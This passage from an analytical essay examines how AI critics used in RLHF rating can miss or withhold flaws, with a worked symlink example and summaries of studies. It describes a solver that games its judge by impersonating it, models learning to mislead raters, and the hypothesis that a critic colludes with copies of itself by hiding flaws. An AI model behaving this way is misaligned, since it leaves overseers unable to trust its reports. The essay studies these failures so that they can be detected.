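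On open-ended work, a model may also overlook faults because it has poor taste. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's tasks, such as designing charts and planning research, and grades them by the standard it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a graph with too much information, while a human designer's version was clean and simple. A model that makes cluttered charts may not recognize clutter as a fault in anyone's chart. A critic based on that model would then leave the clutter out of its critique because it didn't detect the flaw, even if it had no preference for its own work.

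### What can still reach the rater

Critics such as CriticGPT take a question and a finished answer as input, so self-attribution bias should mostly not affect them. It could affect a coding agent that reviews its own change at the end of a session and passes the review to a rater. The developer can avoid this by running the review separately.

A critic's failure to report flaws it can detect can affect the rater whether the critic works in the conversation that produced the answer or in a new one, because Saunders and colleagues measured this gap with a critic that was also given the question and the finished answer. A preference for familiar text can also affect the rater in both cases, because the answer's wording is the same.

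The effect of a critic's preference for its own model family depends on what the rater is comparing. In RLHF, both answers usually come from the same model. A critic that underreports flaws in its own family's answers will then do so about equally for both, and most of the bias cancels out when the rater picks one. The bias doesn't cancel out when raters score answers one at a time, or when a developer compares its own model with a competitor's. In that comparison, a critic from the same family as the developer's model could tilt the result by reporting fewer of that model's flaws.

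Some bias may remain even when one model wrote both answers, because one of them is usually more predictable than the other. If the critic is milder on the predictable one, it will raise more objections to a correct but unusual answer. This is a guess based on how judges score answers. The studies of self-preference and family preference measured scores, choices and verdicts, and a judge that gives a slightly higher score may still list the same flaws.

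### Could a critic withhold flaws deliberately?

More worryingly, a capable model could recognise that another copy of itself wrote an answer and choose not to report the answer's flaws. Khullar and colleagues describe this as a hypothesis from earlier work on collusion, in which several AI systems coordinate to evade the people or models that monitor them. To a rater, this would look like any other omission.

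None of the evidence in this section shows that critics deliberately hide flaws. In the 2022 experiment, the models had learned to imitate human critiques and had no obvious reason to hide anything. The gap between their judgements and their critiques has simpler explanations, such as style cues and the difficulty of putting a suspicion into words. In the later studies of silent correction, the models fixed the errors, which suggests they were not trying to conceal them.

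The authorship experiment is mild evidence against deliberate leniency. If a model protected its own work on purpose, telling it that it had written an insecure patch should have lowered its risk rating, but the rating barely moved. This isn't conclusive, because a model trying to hide a bias might distrust the label or suspect a test.

Khullar and colleagues tested models that were very unlikely to be scheming, yet these models judged their own work leniently, much as colluding models would. They conclude that unexpected leniency in a critic is weak evidence of bad intent, and that a developer who has ruled out bad intent still has to check for leniency.

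The comparison of judgement and critique could be adapted to look for withholding. A developer would collect flawed answers from the critic's own lineage and equally difficult ones from another. In separate new conversations, the critic would judge whether each answer has a flaw and write a critique of it. If it detected flaws equally well in both groups but named them less often in its own lineage's answers, the difference would have to come from what it reports. That still wouldn't prove intent, since the critic might find some flaws harder to describe, but finding no difference between the groups would be reassuring. Saunders and colleagues' experiment can't settle the question, because each model judged and criticised only its own answers.

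## What training on critic-assisted ratings selects for

A critic that withholds a flaw has the same effect on training as one that misses it. If the rater doesn't find the flaw independently, the flawed answer can win its comparison, and nothing pushes the next version of the answering model to stop making the mistake.

### One round of the loop

Suppose the answering model writes two versions of the function that should open only files inside "/safedir". Answer A tests whether the path starts with "/safedir". Answer B uses os.path.commonpath, which CriticGPT recommended. Neither resolves symlinks first, so both can still follow a link inside the folder and open a file outside it.

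The critic comments on A's test and writes nothing about B. The rater tries "/safedir_other/x" on both functions, sees that A opens the file and B refuses, and chooses B. That verdict is right, and the rater might not have reached it without the critique. From this comparison and others like it, the reward model learns to give higher scores to functions that use commonpath. Reinforcement learning then makes the answering model write them more often.

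In the next round, both answers use commonpath. The critic reports nothing, and the rater picks the answer that reads better. Both answers have the symlink vulnerability, so neither choice can penalise it. The model now writes safer code, but the loop can't correct the mistake it still makes.

### Five rounds in numbers

Suppose that 10% of answers contain detectable flaws, which the critic usually finds, and another 10% contain shared flaws, which it tends to miss because it has the same weakness as the answering model. Raters who work with the critic catch 90% of the detectable flaws and 10% of the shared ones. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each round of training cuts a flaw's frequency by half its catch rate, which is 45% for detectable flaws and 5% for shared ones. After *t* rounds, detectable flaws appear in 10% × 0.55ᵗ of answers and shared flaws in 10% × 0.95ᵗ.

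The table gives the number of flaws per 1,000 answers.

| Rounds of training | Detectable flaws | Shared flaws | Flaws raters catch | Flaws raters miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 55 | 95 | 59 | 91 |
| 2 | 30 | 90 | 36 | 84 |
| 5 | 5 | 77 | 12 | 70 |

After five rounds, detectable flaws are down to 0.5% of answers and shared flaws to 7.7%. Together they have fallen from 20% to 8.2%, so the model has improved. But raters now catch only about 15% of the remaining flaws, down from 50% at the start. A developer who counts only the flaws raters report would see an 88% drop, while unreported flaws fell by only 30%.

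The catch rate on the model's own flaws fell because training removed the ones that were easy to catch. The critic did not get worse. If the developer tested it and the raters on planted flaws, half of them detectable and half shared, they would catch 50% both before and after training.

Raters who work alone also have blind spots, and training on their ratings selects for the flaws they miss. If they catch 20% of the detectable flaws and 40% of the shared ones, 59 detectable and 33 shared flaws remain per 1,000 answers after five rounds. The total of 92 is ten more than with the critic, but the raters miss only 67 of those flaws, slightly fewer than the 70 that assisted raters miss. By the seventh round, the model trained without the critic also has fewer flaws in total, because shared flaws fall by 20% a round without the critic and by only 5% with it.

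This comparison depends on the critic's help lowering raters' catch rate on shared flaws from 40% to 10%. If raters working alone would also catch only 10%, shared flaws decline at the same rate either way and the critic only helps. The result therefore depends heavily on how much less raters find for themselves when they have a critique to work through. People have over-relied on other forms of AI help in this way, but how much they do so with critiques is unknown.

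The rule that ties a flaw's decline to its catch rate is also made up. In real training, a flaw that nobody catches could become more common, for instance if it lets the model give shorter and more confident answers. A developer may also replace the critic between rounds, and a better critic would make some shared flaws detectable.

### The experiment that was too expensive

The direct test is to train one answering model on assisted ratings and another on unassisted ratings, then compare their answers. McAleese and colleagues called this the ideal evaluation of a critic but didn't run it because of the cost. They assumed instead that if contractors catch more bugs, their ratings will produce a better model. The new, consistent biases they warned about are one reason this assumption could fail.

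The experiment would need a measure of quality that comes from neither the critic nor the raters it assists. If assisted raters judged the two finished models, they would overlook the same flaws they had overlooked in training. Hidden tests could provide this measure for code, but judging essays or legal advice would require experts with plenty of time.

Published work has tested parts of the loop. The 2024 study by Wen and colleagues of how RLHF can mislead people covers raters working without a critic. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they built a reward that imitated raters. People in a pilot had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests each, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest of the roughly 34 tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise.

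After the model was trained, people approved incorrect programs more often. The rate rose by 18.3 percentage points on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. On questions about stories, the increase was 24.1 points. In the terms of the worked example, the catch rate fell. According to the researchers, the trained model wrote partly wrong programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests, and it made fewer of the common errors that people check for.

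However, the later check of the code casts doubt on the size of these effects. The story result disappeared when the original researchers repaired the set-up. They didn't rerun the programming task, but the ICLR Blogposts article reports that the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and capped programs at 384 tokens (short pieces of text). This cap could push a model towards dense, hard-to-read code, whatever the raters reward. The programming result still illustrates how a model can learn to pass exactly the checks that people make, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

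### Training with a critic in the reward

The closest test of the whole loop was a Google DeepMind experiment on mathematics problems, with an AI judge in place of the human rater. Kenton and colleagues compared training with and without the critic.

Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. The solver had started to insert comments that impersonated the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

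With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic, and then stayed near that level. A third model, trained with rewards for matching reference answers, reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap to that model. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points because, on tasks without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

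This is encouraging for critics that share a lineage with the answering model, because the solver and critic were the same model. If that model's blind spots had made its critiques useless, the critic would have brought no improvement. The remaining gap to 77.3% might come partly from flaws that both roles miss, but the reason accuracy levelled off is unknown, and it could be something else, such as the word limit on critiques.

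The result may not carry over to human raters, because the judge came from the same model family as the solver and people may make different mistakes. The result also comes from mathematics, which has definite answers, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to recognise on subjective tasks.

They also tested a possible remedy for false alarms: letting the solver reply to the critique before the judge decides. This made no difference with the normal judge. With the weakened judge, it raised accuracy almost to the level of the normal judge with a critic and no reply. The solver's replies used capitals and accused the critic, but the judge went back to looking at mathematical details.

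### Critiques that feed a reward label

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked more closely at one step, the verdict that would become a reward. A strong model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The same model, acting as critic, then argued for or against the answer, and a weaker model from the same company judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the judge also gave verdicts without a critic, after the strong model had argued for its own answer.

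The critic improved the labels for three of the five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weights correct and incorrect answers equally. The judge accepted incorrect answers 7 to 10 points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Reducing wrong acceptances is more valuable than reducing wrong rejections, because accepting an incorrect answer rewards the model for a mistake, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

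In the other two pairs, the critic didn't help. It was no better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic's argument to read. In one of these pairs, OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, a review of the judge's correct verdicts found that it had done its own checking in 67–82% of them without a critic and only 16–31% with one.

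Where the critic did help, the judge became about as good as the critic and no better, scoring within 3 points of it. The critic's mistakes were mostly wrong answers that it had endorsed. A model trained on such labels would therefore lose reward for the errors the critic recognises but keep it for many of the others, as in the worked example. But Elasky and colleagues didn't train a model on the labels, and they note that better labels don't guarantee a better model.

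Human labels made with AI help can also lead to better reward models. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, people labelled pairs of answers with and without an AI that checked facts and supplied specialist knowledge. The assisted labels matched a set of trusted human labels more closely, especially on questions with an objective answer. Reward models trained on the carefully verified data improved on all of the paper's benchmarks. The assistance was not a critique, though, and the data differed in other ways, such as clearer instructions for the labellers. The trusted labels also came from people, so comparing against them can't reveal a flaw that people generally miss.

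### What damaged critiques do to a trained model

Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, measured how flawed critiques affect trained models, but in their study the critiques helped a model rather than a human rater. The model drafted a description of a video, an expert critiqued it, and the model revised it until it was right. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL, an open model that takes video as input, on the drafts, critiques and final descriptions. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to damage the critiques in controlled ways and repeated the training.

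| Critiques used for training | Quality of descriptions | Choosing the better description | Quality of critiques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human, with a second person's check | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Human, without that check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Human, with the suggested fix removed | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Human, with a needed correction removed | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Human, with a false point put in | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
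| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |

The middle column shows how often the trained model preferred the corrected description to the faulty draft, where guessing would give 50%. False points lowered this rate to the level of guessing, and omissions did almost as much harm. This matters for critic-assisted ratings because omissions are the errors that raters can't check, and a reward model has to tell good descriptions from bad ones.

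The experiment is harsher than real use, since the researchers apparently damaged every critique that contained a correction, while a critic that misses one type of flaw would leave most critiques intact. The model also trained directly on the critiques, without a rater checking them first. A rater might have rejected some of the false points but probably would not have noticed the omissions. The first and last columns measure how closely the text matches human reference texts from the same checked process, which favours the model trained on checked critiques.

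### Agreement doesn't reveal a shared error

A developer might hope to catch a critic's mistakes by giving each answer to several raters. This works for slips that individual raters make, but it doesn't work for an error that all of them take from the same critique. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why with panels of AI judges. Each judge's score is the answer's true quality plus an error:

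score = quality + error

Suppose five judges score an answer 7, 8, 8, 7 and 8. Its quality might be 7.6, with small errors that cancel out, or 4.6, with every judge about three points too generous. No analysis of the scores alone can tell these cases apart, because disagreement between judges measures only the part of their errors that they don't share.

Optimisation then makes the shared part worse. If a model writes *K* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest average score, the winner is likely to be an answer that the judges overrate. Suppose the judges' errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. For roughly bell-shaped errors, Afrin and Shihab prove that a panel of *J* judges overstates the winner's quality, on average, by at most

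√(2 × v × ln K), where v = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

With 32 answers, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, this limit is 2.6 for one judge and 2.0 for five. Adding more judges can't lower it below 1.9. If the errors were unrelated, five judges would lower it to 1.2.

In a test on 120 school mathematics problems, a very weak model wrote 32 answers to each. At least one answer was correct for 37% of the problems, but choosing the answer with the highest average score from five judges gave a correct one for only 10%. Single judges did 2.8 points worse and overrated their choices more. None of the more complex ways to combine the scores clearly picked better answers than the plain average. A small pilot that trained models on the judges' preferences was inconclusive.

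Raters who all read the same critique resemble such a panel, with the critic as the source of their shared error. Asking raters to confirm their own verdicts may not help much either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between two texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Wu also used corrupted preferences to select answers. At 50% corruption, the selected answers were no better than random ones, yet the reward model's scores kept rising. If corruption means swapped labels, the poor answers are unsurprising, because swapping half the labels at random leaves no information. The rising scores are the useful warning, because developers watch them during training.

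*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes how a single consistent error can steer an optimisation. An AI agent reviewed documents and correctly flagged missing tax clauses, but a bug in the test data marked this as a mistake. An automatic search then rewrote the agent's instructions to raise its score and removed the tax rules, which made its work worse even though the score went up. No rater was involved, and the search changed instructions instead of training a model, but a critic that regularly objects to something correct could push an answering model the same way.

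### Why OpenAI separates its verifiers

A critic can also influence a model more directly if the developer uses the same critic as a training reward and as the reviewer that people see. Trębacz and colleagues advise against this because a single verifier for both "risks failure in both". The two uses need different settings, mainly because a check used in training can tolerate more false alarms than a reviewer for people.

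The worked example suggests another reason. If a verifier has served as the reward for several rounds, training has already removed most of the flaws it can find. The remaining flaws are mostly ones it misses, so it would give many clean reviews of the finished model's work. Trębacz and colleagues warn separately that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

A separate verifier can still share a lineage with the generator, as OpenAI's code reviewer and code generator do because they are the same underlying model. Since introducing the reviewer, OpenAI has seen fewer merged changes that later needed a bug fix. This is more reassuring than the rate at which the reviewer's comments are accepted, because these bugs come to light when something breaks, even if the reviewer never commented on them. But OpenAI gives no figure, and some bugs stay hidden for a long time.

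### Safeguards, and how well tested they are

**Unassisted ratings on a sample.** The developer gives a random share of answers to raters who don't see a critique, and compares the flaws they report with those from assisted raters. In the worked example, assisted raters report more flaws before training, 100 per 1,000 answers against 60. After two rounds they report fewer, 36 against 42, and after five rounds 12 against 32. The developer could conclude from this reversal that the critic now causes raters to miss more flaws than it helps them find. The developer could also see which type of flaw is involved, because the unassisted raters would keep reporting it.

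This only works for flaws that people can find without help. It also needs raters who are practiced at working alone, and they could lose that practice if everyone normally works from a critique. Shi and colleagues and the DeepMind fact-checking study used unassisted groups in this way to measure the effect of AI help, but neither trained a model on the results. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) covers the related problem of training a model from a few human labels and many cheaper, biased AI labels. The same approach might let a developer correct assisted ratings as well as monitor them, but the biased labels in the paper are made entirely by AI.

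Of these safeguards, researchers have tested planted flaws the most. During repeated training, though, they have the weakness shown in the worked example, where the catch rate on planted flaws stayed at 50% while the model's own flaws became harder to catch. A developer could reduce this problem by planting copies of flaws that unassisted raters or users have recently found in the model's answers. The evidence on planted flaws is about detection, and doesn't show whether repeated tests of this kind keep a trained model honest.

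If a critic is kept out of the training reward and only audits finished models, training doesn't select for flaws that it misses, so its reports remain informative. But the developer then loses the critic's help in training, which Kenton and colleagues found can be substantial. One compromise is to use one critic to assist raters and another, preferably from a different lineage, for audits. Leaving the critic's own score out of the reward isn't enough, because the critic still affects the reward through the verdicts of raters who read its comments. OpenAI separates its reviewer from its training checks, but it hasn't published a comparison with a model trained without that separation.

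A stronger AI judge is a less dependable auditor than it may seem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against one AI judge learned adversarial outputs that also scored highly on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark judged by a strong AI model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) recommends a check from outside the loop. Its experiments found that acting automatically on an AI judge's unreliable comments can leave the work worse than doing nothing, and suggested that the harm grows with more automation. For the "/safedir" function, an outside check could be a program that creates a symlink in the folder and tries to open it. Both answers would fail that test from the start, and would still fail it after five rounds of training if the hole remained.
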